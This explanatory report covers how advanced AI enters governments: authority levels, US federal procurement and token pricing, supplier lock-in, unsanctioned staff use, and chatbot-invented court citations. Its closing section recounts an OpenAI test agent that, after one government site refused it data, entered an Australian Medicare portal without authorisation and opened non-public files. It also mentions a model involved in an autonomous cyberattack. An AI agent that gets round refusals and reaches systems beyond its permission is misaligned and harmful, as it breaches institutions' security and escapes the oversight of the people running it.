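# How advanced AI could enter government and other institutions

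## What it means for AI to enter an institution

Governments, armed forces, courts and companies have run parts of their work on computers for decades. Since the early 2020s, many have also adopted general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can draft a letter, summarise a case file or write software. US federal agencies publish a yearly list of their AI uses, and FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 3,611 across 56 agencies, more than double the year before. AI can enter an institution when a clerk opens a chatbot without asking anyone, when a ministry spends two years buying one, or when a president orders every department to adopt one. Its effect on people outside the institution also varies widely, because it may only answer a clerk's questions or it may be able to stop someone's payments.

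### Advanced AI and the software already in place

Advanced AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the frontier of capability, and the more capable systems that will follow them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) calls AI "general-purpose" if it can perform many kinds of task instead of one specialised function. The report also distinguishes a model, which is the trained core (such as GPT-5), from a system, which is that core plus the interface, filters, web access and links to other software that make it useful (such as ChatGPT). An agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Institutions adopt systems, and a model that is fairly harmless in a chat window can become consequential once an engineer connects it to a payments database.

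Most software in government offices is one of two older kinds, rule-based or predictive. Rule-based software follows instructions that programmers wrote out in full, such as refusing a claim if household income exceeds the limit. Predictive software learns from past cases to produce one sort of score, such as the likelihood that a claim contains an error. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is trialling a predictive model to select claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, for closer review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Unlike such a model, a general-purpose system can read a claimant's documents, write to her, summarise her appeal and help the department's lawyers with something unrelated. For this reason, Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, treats general-purpose AI as infrastructure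 used across contexts, which makes it harder to evaluate and makes responsibility harder to assign.

Official counts don't separate advanced AI from simpler kinds. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets management rules for US federal agencies. Its definition of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) includes all machine learning, however simple, but excludes software that runs only on human-written rules. A list based on that definition mixes chatbots with models that rank tax returns for audit. The jump to 3,611 reflects real growth, but the count doesn't show how much of that growth is in advanced AI.

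In this report, an institution is an organisation that makes decisions affecting people under standing rules and outlasts the individuals who staff it, such as a benefits agency, an army, a court, a bank or an AI company. Deployment is the step that makes a system available for its intended use, either inside the company that built it or to outside customers. A route is the sequence of steps by which an institution comes to use an AI system, from the first person who wants it to the last permission it receives. Routes differ in how far they integrate AI into the institution. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) contrasts the "micro" level, where individual employees use assistants to speed up their own tasks, with integration that automates an institution's processes or changes how it reaches decisions.

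### Four levels of authority

An AI system's permissions are separate from its capabilities. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by six engineers at ExxonMobil, compares AI systems to employees, who may be able to do a job alone but still need a signature first. It argues that capability sets an upper limit and the organisation chooses how far below it to stay. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise treats autonomy as a design decision, defining it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement.

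Scales of this kind are old, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. Recent scales tend to have five levels, but four are enough to describe how AI enters an institution: a system may inform, recommend, act after approval, or act alone.

Suppose a woman loses some of her hours at work and applies for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps). Someone has to find out who lives in her household and what they earn, apply the rules, set an amount, tell her the result and pay her.

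If the AI informs, the caseworker still does all of this but consults the system along the way. Code for America (2026), a civic technology non-profit, announced such a tool with Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Caseworkers ask it a question about a case and receive an answer based on federal, state and county policy. A wrong answer can still lead to a wrong decision, but only if the caseworker believes it.

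If the AI recommends, it reads the application and the pay slips and proposes an outcome: refuse, approve, or look again at the reported income. US states are buying software that works at roughly this level. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes systems that scan applications for likely mistakes before benefits go out. The DWP's trial belongs here too, since the department insists that its staff decide every selected case. But being selected for review is still a burden. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, reports that only 21 per cent of these reviews find a payment error. That figure describes the review programme, not the new model's accuracy, but it means that about four in five of the people reviewed went through the process despite having done nothing wrong.

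If the AI acts after approval, it fills in the determination, calculates the amount, drafts the notice and queues the payment, and the caseworker presses a button to approve it. At the matching point on their scale, Zheng and colleagues require either that a person approve the action or that the organisation be able to reverse it or limit the damage. Their examples are a change to a code repository, which engineers can undo, and a command to a chemical plant, which they can't. A benefits claim falls in between, because the agency can pay the woman's arrears in March but can't undo her having gone short in January.

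If the AI acts alone, the person concerned receives a notice that no official has seen. Staff may handle only the cases that the system passes up to them, or they may set the policy in advance and monitor the totals. Errors then come less from slips in single cases than from badly written instructions that the system applies to every case. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay below this level of autonomy, though this is a judgement from inside one large company, not a survey. *Defining AI Agents*, a 2026 compendium, repeats a 2025 finding that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Much depends on how broad the task is, since a fairly weak agent can run unsupervised if its task is simple and well defined, as Feng and colleagues point out. Much older software has also made final decisions in practice. An Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, who lost three of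 her eight hours of daily care in 2016, told the news service Context that "the computer made the decision" (*Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans*).

Her remark also points to the weakest distinction in the scale, the one between recommending and deciding. Even when a person formally makes the decision, whether they really decide depends on what they do with the AI's recommendation. US federal rules label a use of AI high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must then test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment and offer the people affected a timely human review. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, guidance from the director of the government's personnel office, reads "principal basis" strictly.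 The test is "functional, not formal" and depends on what actually supplied the justification for the decision. If an official studied the file and reached their own view, the justification came from their judgement. But if officials ratify AI outputs without looking at the underlying record, it came from the AI, whoever signed. A written rationale that merely restates the AI's does not count as the official's own justification.

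This is a good test, and it also applies to benefits, although Kupor wrote it for hiring at federal agencies and states run SNAP. But the guidance exists mainly to speed up adoption, and an office that documents independent review can avoid the heavier duties. The office therefore has a reason to document the review whether or not its staff have time to do it.

Time is usually the main constraint. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, decision-support software helped cut the average time to process a claim from 141 days to 81. FedTech reports that the department's accuracy is 94% when counted by issue but 83% when counted by claim. These figures are consistent if a typical claim raises about three issues and errors are independent (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.83). We can't tell from them how many of the mistakes came from the software, but a reviewer who checks one issue at a time can see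 a 6% error rate while about one veteran in six gets a flawed decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) observed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Here, caseworkers who used to decide claims now have to quickly catch errors they didn't make.

### Access, authority and removal

An AI system inside an institution can gain authority, gain access to data and tools, and become hard to remove, and any of these can increase without the others.

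Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's access to tools from its autonomy. An agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision, while an agent with a browser, a file system and a code editor may stop to ask its user before each step. In the benefits office, a policy-lookup tool needs only the published rules, a tool that checks income needs pay records, and one that pays claims needs write access to the payments system. Wide access is risky even when an agent has little authority, because an agent connected to the payments system can make a payment that nobody authorised unless the software itself blocks it. Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, told a conference in June 2026 that agents "can do things that you may not expect" and need constant testing, including in live use, according to MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*.

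The same agency shows how an institution can come to depend on a system that has hardly any authority. Its staff used to struggle to find policy guidance and sometimes resorted to Google. The agency then built a chatbot that answers questions and links to the relevant policy. MeriTalk reports that frontline employees now use it daily and that the agency has opened an interface that lets its other applications call it. The chatbot only provides information, but it becomes harder to switch off with each application that comes to rely on it and each employee who never learns the old search system. An institution is in lock-in when leaving a supplier or system is too hard to be practical.

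OMB advises agencies to consider contract terms that prevent lock-in and requires them to stop using high-impact AI that fails the minimum safeguards. But an agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard if meeting it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", which is easier to argue the more those operations depend on the system.

People who study catastrophic risk care about how AI enters an institution because the route determines who controls the system, how closely anyone checks it, and whether the institution can stop using it. Vaintrob describes several ways this could go badly: whoever controls a government's AI systems might shape their behaviour in ways that successors find very hard to change, reliance on AI might weaken the government's oversight of the companies that make it, and a crisis might push agencies to install powerful agents with little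 testing. Agents add to the risk because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, they act on their own and leave people less opportunity to intervene before a failure does harm. The most extreme outcomes are a small group using AI to seize power, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over institutions as AI replaces their labour. Despite these risks, Vaintrob wants the US government to adopt AI steadily, arguing that agencies that hold back now will have less expertise and weaker bargaining power when they are eventually forced to hurry.

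### Five questions, and two meanings of "soon"

The same five questions apply to every route, from a clerk's chatbot to a military programme.

1. Who wants it? In the SNAP case, states face financial penalties under stricter federal rules if they make too many payment errors, and Marketplace reports that they are spending millions of dollars on untested systems. Fear of the penalty is driving the purchases, ahead of any proof that the products work.
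2. Do the data exist in a form the system can use? Vaintrob counts undigitised records, sensitive information and conflicting data policies among the reasons governments lag behind companies.
3. Does a product exist? A partnership announcement or a demonstration is weaker evidence than a tool with daily users.
4. Who can say no? A security office, a budget committee, a court or a trade union may each be able to stop a system. OMB has told agencies to let officials accept AI risks at the lowest appropriate level, which shortens the queue of people whose refusal counts.
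5. How much authority does the system end up with? Kupor's functional test gives a better answer than the launch announcement.

A route can do well on the first four and badly on the last, so early entry isn't necessarily deep. Entry is early if people start using a system soon, and deep if the system has substantial authority and access and would be hard to remove. The Department of Veterans Affairs has an internal chatbot, VA GPT, with more than 95,000 users, who say that it saves them two to three hours a week. This entry is early and very broad, but user counts are weak evidence of who or what makes decisions, and this one doesn't show that the chatbot has any say over a veteran's claim.

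AI may first enter an institution with little authority, but that first step may still affect what comes later. If the model was already capable of more, the organisation can expand the system's permissions without buying anything new. An organisation can also start small under lighter rules. OMB exempts pilots of high-impact AI from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified them.

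## Buying commercial AI products

The simplest way for an institution to start using advanced AI is to buy an existing commercial product. US federal agencies have done this on a large scale since August 2025, and they publish more about it than most buyers do. A federal purchase typically involves a security authorisation, a government-wide price agreement, some testing and an agency licence. The agency may then connect the product to its own data and later let agents work with it. Licences give staff a chatbot that can inform them, but the system gets much access or authority only in the later steps, which most agencies seem to be just beginning.

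### From authorisation to agents

Before staff can put government data into a cloud service, officials must approve its security. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the service for the whole government, and each agency then grants its own authority to operate. Both reviews suit software that rarely changes. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes FedRAMP as a one-time process with most of the work at the start, and respondents to a White House consultation complained that neither review keeps pace with AI. A reform called FedRAMP 20x is meant to drop some slower requirements, such as finding an agency sponsor.

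The level of authorisation limits what data the product may handle. Claude for Government has FedRAMP High status, which according to Carahsoft, a reseller, lets it handle law enforcement data and other sensitive but unclassified material. But the supplier can change the model inside an authorised service. In August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which had FedRAMP authorisation. An agency that bought the chatbot in 2025 could therefore get a much more capable system without buying anything new. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, notes that the release came weeks after one of the models was involved in an autonomous cyberattack.

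The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, handles the next step. In August 2025, it added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts that agencies can order from (GSA, 2025). Its OneGov programme also negotiates a single price for the whole government. Agencies used to bargain separately for identical software and often paid different amounts, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. GSA made nearly two dozen OneGov deals in about nine months.

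Agencies can compare models from several suppliers on USAi, a shared platform that GSA launched in August 2025. (MeriTalk distinguishes it from US AI, a Maryland company that sells software through OneGov.) Its dashboard shows how well a model performs for particular uses and how likely it is to disclose information it shouldn't. Agencies can rerun the evaluations as often as they like, and GSA has no general rule for how often they should. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, told FedScoop that such guidance would be "kind of a platitude" until GSA understood the specific use (*GSA touts federal AI adoption despite unanswered ROI questions*).

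The agency then places an order, directly or through a reseller, and its staff get accounts. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov, giving about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. Garland (2026), in *The coming AI reckoning*, points out that this slightly exceeds the estimated size of the federal workforce. The figure counts people with access, possibly some of them more than once, and is very little evidence of actual use. OpenAI claims just over a million users across federal, state and local government.

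A chatbot without access to the agency's files can only work on what staff type or paste into it. Connectors let it search shared documents, email or case systems. Carahsoft's guide lists Microsoft 365, Google Workspace and Slack among systems Claude can link to. In October 2026 Google previewed a version of Gemini for governments that includes agents from other companies and connectors to frequently used systems. FedScoop's *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) already uses it.

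Connecting an AI model to an institution's data and working systems usually takes longer than buying accounts, because somebody has to sort out permissions, old databases and contracts. Agencies often hire a company called an integrator to do this. They can also find that their contract doesn't give them the rights they need. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that emergency management officials couldn't share some outputs of a mapping model with federal and state partners. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* explains that the agency hadn't secured the necessary data rights when it signed the contract.

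Agents are already on sale too. In July 2026 GSA announced a discount on products from CORAS, a software company whose agents take over analysis, reporting and paperwork. In GSA's release, the company describes the agents as working with "a person approving every result", which puts them at the level of acting after approval. Other products on the schedule let agencies build their own agents.

### What the federal inventory counts

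The government's yearly list of AI uses should show how far agencies have gone in buying commercial AI products. It is useful but needs careful reading, starting with the growth rate. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the increase in listed uses over 2024 at 105%, while Brookings puts it at 69%.

Both growth rates use the same 2025 total, 3,611 uses, but different 2024 baselines. The government first published a 2024 list of 1,757 uses at 37 agencies, as FedScoop reported at the time. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) dates that version to 16 December 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) carries an updated version from 23 January 2025. The later total was 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, the figure in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. The 2025 total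 is 2.06 times the first baseline and 1.69 times the second, so both growth rates are arithmetically right. The lower rate is the better estimate because its baseline is more complete.

Even 69% overstates how much agencies' use of AI grew. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use hadn't changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started to list research and development uses that it previously left out. Without NASA, the total grew from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%. Clearer reporting rules may also explain some of that growth.

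The inventory excludes the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community, and other agencies needn't list national security uses. It also largely misses purchases of off-the-shelf commercial AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) calls it "impracticable" to report every use of these products individually, so agencies certify those uses in consolidated form. An agency could give ChatGPT to 50,000 people without adding an individual entry. Yet Brookings found that some agencies had listed statistical programming languages such as R, in a few cases more than once.

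Among entries that give a stage of development, nearly 60% are pilots or not yet deployed. Agencies split about evenly between building in-house and contracting for projects not yet deployed, but contractors were involved in 72% of deployed uses. Brookings suggests two possible explanations. Agencies may have recently become better at building their own tools, or they may be able to build prototypes but need outside help to put them into service. The data don't show which is right, and most entries don't list who developed the system. If the second explanation is right, the contractors who provide that help have a lot of influence over which pilots become permanent.

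Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said in a speech that in 2025 more than three quarters of "CFO Act agencies" each reported deploying a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. These are the 24 largest agencies, so his claim covers about 19 of them. This is a little hard to reconcile with Brookings, which counts only 13 reporting agencies with more than 15,000 staff. Both can be true if several mid-sized agencies gave a chatbot to nearly everyone, or if Ueland's figure includes contractors. Either way, chatbots have spread much further than the count of 3,611 suggests.

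### The end of one-dollar pricing

Much of this buying happened at prices close to zero. GSA announced ChatGPT at $1 per agency in August 2025, and offers for Claude and Gemini followed within weeks. GSA later added xAI's Grok at $0.42. GSA says agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. Suppliers presumably wanted customers who would later pay more. Edwards warned in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* (August 2025) that the government could become reliant on a few companies.

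In autumn 2026, usage-based charges replaced two of the three best-known offers. The OpenAI terms come from FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, the Anthropic terms from MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*, and the Google terms from FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

| Supplier | Introductory price | Terms in late 2026 |
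|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage charges from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 (per agency in some accounts, per user in others) | 40% off usage charges, announced 27 October 2026 with no end date |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | Same price, extended to 28 February 2027 |

Neither of the new agreements requires a minimum purchase. Agencies pay by the token, a piece of text usually a bit shorter than a word, and tokens the model writes cost more than tokens it reads.

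An example shows what this could mean for a budget. The usage is invented. An agency has 10,000 staff, each of whom sends 20 requests a day on 220 working days, which makes 44 million requests a year. Each request uses 3,000 input tokens (a question and a few pages of a document) and 500 output tokens. Over the year that comes to 132 billion input tokens and 22 billion output tokens. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the agency pays

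132,000 × $4 + 22,000 × $20 = $528,000 + $440,000 = $968,000.

That is about $97 per employee before any discount, which is a big jump from $1 but cheap for office software. OpenAI has also waived its usual fee of $15 per user per month, which would have cost this agency $1.8 million a year.

Agents could cost much more, because an agent may reread the same documents many times, call other software and check its own work. If every request became an agent task that used 50 times as many tokens, the agency's bill would be about $48 million, or $4,840 per employee. If just 2% of requests became such tasks, the bill would still almost double, to about $1.9 million.

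Buyers also have trouble predicting their usage. The research firm Gartner says suppliers aren't transparent about how they calculate and bill tokens, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Forrester, another research firm, warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results*, an opinion piece by a former Defense Department official, objects to token pricing because a supplier earns more when an agent loops through extra steps, whether or not the work improves. It recommends paying for outcomes instead, though the former official hasn't found an agreement that prices access to a model that way.

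Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, expects federal use of AI to slow over the next eight to ten months as introductory deals expire. According to ExecutiveGov, he says agencies have relied heavily on trials and discounts and are starting to ration tokens, as some private companies already do. This is one official's forecast, but his reasoning is plausible. If the example above is roughly right, the slowdown should mainly affect agents and heavy users, since ordinary chat stays affordable. Agencies could keep expanding their use of chatbots while holding back on the uses that would give AI more authority.

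Anthropic says weekly active users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold between February and October 2026. Business Today (2026) notes that nobody has independently verified this figure. All of that growth happened while the introductory offer was available, so it is weak evidence about demand at the new prices.

### Supplier lock-in

Garland, a procurement lawyer, thinks the low prices matter less than what agencies build while those prices last. He thinks a $1 deal could, after thirty years of renewals, turn into something like the Department of Veterans Affairs' 2025 contract for Microsoft software, which costs $930 million a year.

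Garland's main argument is that an agency can own its data without being able to use it elsewhere. Documents and chat records are easy to move between suppliers. But an agency that goes beyond basic chat may also fine-tune a model (train it further on the agency's own examples), build a search index from embeddings (numerical representations of text that allow search by meaning), and configure agents around one supplier's tools. Garland says that these don't transfer, so an agency that switches suppliers loses everything it has taught the system to do. His claim that staff may also grow attached to a particular assistant is more speculative.

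Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, made a narrower complaint in a 2025 protest to GAO. He argued that the cheap offers generally covered the chat interface but not the application programming interface (API), which lets an agency's own software send requests to a model. With API access, an agency can build a tool once and route its requests to whichever supplier it prefers. GAO dismissed the protest on jurisdictional grounds without ruling on the argument.

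The 2026 terms partly address Chaillan's concern, because Anthropic's discount covers the API. Garland's argument still applies, but I think he overstates it. An agency can recompute embeddings from the original documents and reuse its training examples on another model. It would still have to rebuild its agents, test them again and retrain staff, which could be expensive if many offices depend on the agents. The cost of leaving therefore depends heavily on whether the agency kept its source material, instructions and test cases in a form that someone else can use.

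There are reasons to doubt that agencies will do this. GAO reviewed 44 AI contracts and agreements and found that the agencies it examined weren't systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, according to FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says*. Officials said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. In October 2026, HHS announced that it intended to award a contract for Claude models without competition, according to a Nextgov report cited in The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). That might be an early sign of lock-in, or HHS might prefer Claude.

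Competition between suppliers makes agencies less dependent on any one of them, at least for now. Agencies can compare several suppliers on USAi and buy from any of them through OneGov. Thomas also suggests open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. An agency that hosts one can keep using it after a contract ends, although many of these models come from foreign developers, which restricts federal use. Agencies may also need an alternative for reasons other than price. In February 2026, the administration told them to stop using Anthropic's products during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

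### Early, but mostly drafting help?

The British civil service has tested more directly how much a purchased assistant helps staff. In the last three months of 2024, the Government Digital Service ran a trial with 20,000 staff of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, or a little over two hours a week, which is close to what users of the Veterans Affairs chatbot report. But both figures are users' own estimates, and people can misjudge how long a task would otherwise have taken.

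The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot over the same period and reported less favourable results. It distributed 1,000 licences, mostly to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff. Its evaluators also watched people do set tasks with and without Copilot. Users wrote emails and summarised reports faster and better than non-users, but they did worse at data analysis in Excel. The evaluators found no evidence that the time savings had made the department more productive.

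Copilot may still have had an effect, since three months is a short time and a department's output is hard to measure. The models of late 2024 were also much weaker than those on sale two years later, so the Excel result in particular may be out of date. The gap between saving time and getting more done may last longer, because it depends on what people do with the time they save. GSA's Whitman said in 2026 that how to calculate the return on these tools was still an open question.

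The case that commercial purchase comes first looks strong to me on timing. The products exist, agencies could have them for almost nothing, and few people outside the office have reason to object to a drafting assistant. Within about a year, agencies had given chatbots to very large numbers of staff. Employees who use AI without permission can start sooner, but it's hard to think of a faster route that an institution chooses.

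In 2025 and 2026, institutions seem to have used these products mostly for help with drafting. *Federal AI is moving past the pilot phase*, a FedScoop article by two McKinsey partners who work with federal agencies, says that many leaders use AI for personal productivity or isolated pilots without changing the process around it. McKinsey has an interest in saying this because it sells advice on changing processes, but the British evaluation and the number of unfinished pilots also suggest it.

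Still, helping with text can come close to exercising authority, because much government work consists of reading documents and applying instructions to them. The Administration for Children and Families, an agency within HHS, uses AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. An ordinary chatbot can check a grant against a set of instructions, but here the output may affect who keeps their funding.

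Cost may determine how quickly agencies go further. At $97 a year, a chatbot pays for itself if it saves an employee about two hours, so an agency can reasonably buy one without good evidence of its benefits. At $4,840, the agency needs that evidence, and a budget office will probably look for savings in staff time or headcount. That gives the agency a reason to let AI agents finish work that people used to do.

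## Entry that no one in charge approved

A public servant with a phone and a free ChatGPT account can start using AI at work without a contract, a security review or a manager's agreement. IT departments often call such unapproved use shadow AI. Suppliers can also add AI to software that an institution already runs, and AI agents operated by outsiders can reach its systems, both before anyone with the power to refuse has considered it.

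### Staff who use public chatbots

For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. They asked whether respondents used generative AI at work or had in the past, and whether their organisation had adopted AI.

| Region | Have used generative AI | Say their organisation has adopted AI | Minimum share who have used it without reporting adoption |
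|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 84% | just over 50% | about a third |
| United States | 70% | 32% | 38% |
| EU (seven countries) | 65% | 19% | 46% |
| United Kingdom | 55% | 36% | 19% |

The last column is a minimum, found by subtraction. Even if everyone in the EU's 19% has used generative AI, at least another 46% of respondents must have used it while working somewhere that they didn't report as having adopted any. Use has also spread quickly. The same research group found that 22% of British public sector workers were using generative AI in late 2023, so the share more than doubled in about sixteen months.

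These figures are probably too high. The respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and the results aren't weighted to match the workforce. The survey also had no question about permission. A school may not mind teachers using ChatGPT even if it hasn't adopted it, and teachers may not know what their school has bought. Boucher, Tangi and colleagues surveyed public managers in seven EU countries for *GenAI in the shadows*, and most said their organisations already used AI. That is far above 19%, perhaps because managers hear about projects that other staff never see. But a substantial minority of these managers used generative AI themselves or planned to, often on their own initiative.

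Other surveys come closer to measuring unapproved use. Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026), a Thomson Reuters article, cites a finding that 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation hasn't sanctioned. Deloitte found that 31% of British workers, in all sectors, use generative AI without their employer's knowledge, according to ITPro's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying*. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.

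These surveys measure different things, so their results don't really conflict. Someone can break a policy with an approved tool, for example by pasting in personal data, or use an unapproved tool where no policy exists. For public servants, 27% is the closest to a direct answer. It may be too low, since people who hide their use from a manager may also hide it from a survey. In the global study, 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI. A plausible reason comes from Deloitte's survey, in which 64% of respondents worried that managers would think AI could do their jobs.

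Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, reports that 70% of enthusiastic AI users in workplaces with few approved tools use AI for work tasks without their manager knowing. In the same workplaces, a third of the people who use AI at home never use it at work. So a lack of approved tools seems to deter some people from using AI at work and lead others to use their own tools. Google, which sells approved tools to governments, sponsored the survey.

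The information staff enter into these tools can matter more than the number of staff who use them. Participants in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in British local government, said that council staff were secretly putting internal case notes into ChatGPT. One participant said the council had well over a thousand ChatGPT users a month. National guidance had told civil servants never to enter personal or sensitive data, but only 8% of British respondents in the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues knew of the government's framework for generative AI.

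Most of this use is clerical. More than 70% of the generative AI users in that survey write emails with it, and more than half use it to read or edit documents. Working directly with the public is the least common use in every profession. This use is only at the "inform" level of the four-level scale.

### Judges, lawyers and legislators

Judges and elected politicians can also use a chatbot without asking anyone's permission. Unlike other public servants' words, theirs have legal force, and few people supervise how they arrive at them.

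The first well-known failures came from lawyers. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Similar errors later appeared in judges' rulings. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that attributed invented quotations to real cases. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that named people who had no part in the lawsuit. Both judges later explained the errors in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley. An intern for Neals had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy, and a law clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both chambers issued the drafts before the usual checks.

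Fabricated citations are probably the easiest kind of AI influence to catch, because opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look up every cited case. It is much harder to notice when a chatbot's summary leaves out an inconvenient fact. The known examples are therefore weak evidence of how often AI affects the reasoning in a ruling.

Politicians have been more open about using chatbots, at least afterwards. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and a French chatbot, Le Chat, for a second opinion. In 2023, Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT draft an ordinance about stolen water meters. He told his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it only after the council had passed it unanimously. The councillors still read the text and voted for it, so ChatGPT had no authority over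 the outcome, but they might have read it differently had they known.

Nobody has a good estimate of how common this is among legislators. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 59% of the 265 people working in "Legislation and Governance" had used generative AI, but that category includes people in the profession who don't hold office.

### AI that arrives in an update

An agency can end up with AI it never sought, for example when the supplier of a document editor it bought years ago adds a button that summarises documents. When US agencies began listing their commercial AI products separately for 2025, some included AI services built into Adobe programs and iPhones, FedScoop reported.

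Such an update can avoid most of the checks that a new purchase would face:

- The existing contract already covers the product, so procurement officers have no new order to examine.
- The security team approved the product under its old name and may not look at it again. FedRAMP requires suppliers to give notice of significant changes to an authorised cloud service, but it doesn't cover every program or phone app in an office.
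- Any privacy assessment described where data went before the update. The new feature may send documents to a model on another company's servers.
- Staff get no training, and trade unions no consultation, because nobody has announced a project.

An administrator can often switch the feature off. But if it is on by default, someone has to notice it and object, whereas a purchase doesn't happen until someone agrees. The same applies when a supplier replaces the model inside an approved chatbot with a more capable one, as OpenAI did for US agencies in August 2026.

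At a conference that MeriTalk covered, Brandon Dixon, co-founder of the security company Ent, described how human resources staff at a hospitality company uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI assistant. The company had approved WhatsApp but not the assistant. Zscaler, another security company, says that AI features in workplace software are often on by default and that older filters miss them, according to Rowe's *Risks of ‘Shadow AI’*.

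Both claims come from companies that sell protection against this problem, and neither shows how common it is in government. An AI feature from an existing supplier may even be safer than a private ChatGPT account, because the institution has a contract it can enforce. The effect of adding such a feature depends heavily on the software. A summary button in a document editor only informs staff, but a similar update to a benefits system could add a suggested outcome to each case. The AI would then be recommending decisions, and caseworkers might start to follow it before anyone had tested it.

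### The Medicare portal incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally, without the usual safeguards of its public products, and had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent entered the portal after one government body's site refused it the data it was looking for. OpenAI told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

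The government didn't find out for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government released in November:

- 19 June, Australian time: the agent enters the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, 54 days later, during a review of past test and training runs.
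- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. This is another 29 days later.
- 11 September: staff find the email, about 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: staff confirm the weakness, rate the impact as low and take the portal offline.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident.

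OpenAI caused most of the delay, but the government accounted for nine days of it. Staff treated the email as an ordinary security report, and Services Australia's head of cybersecurity didn't tell the AI Safety Institute until a minister's office asked whether he had.

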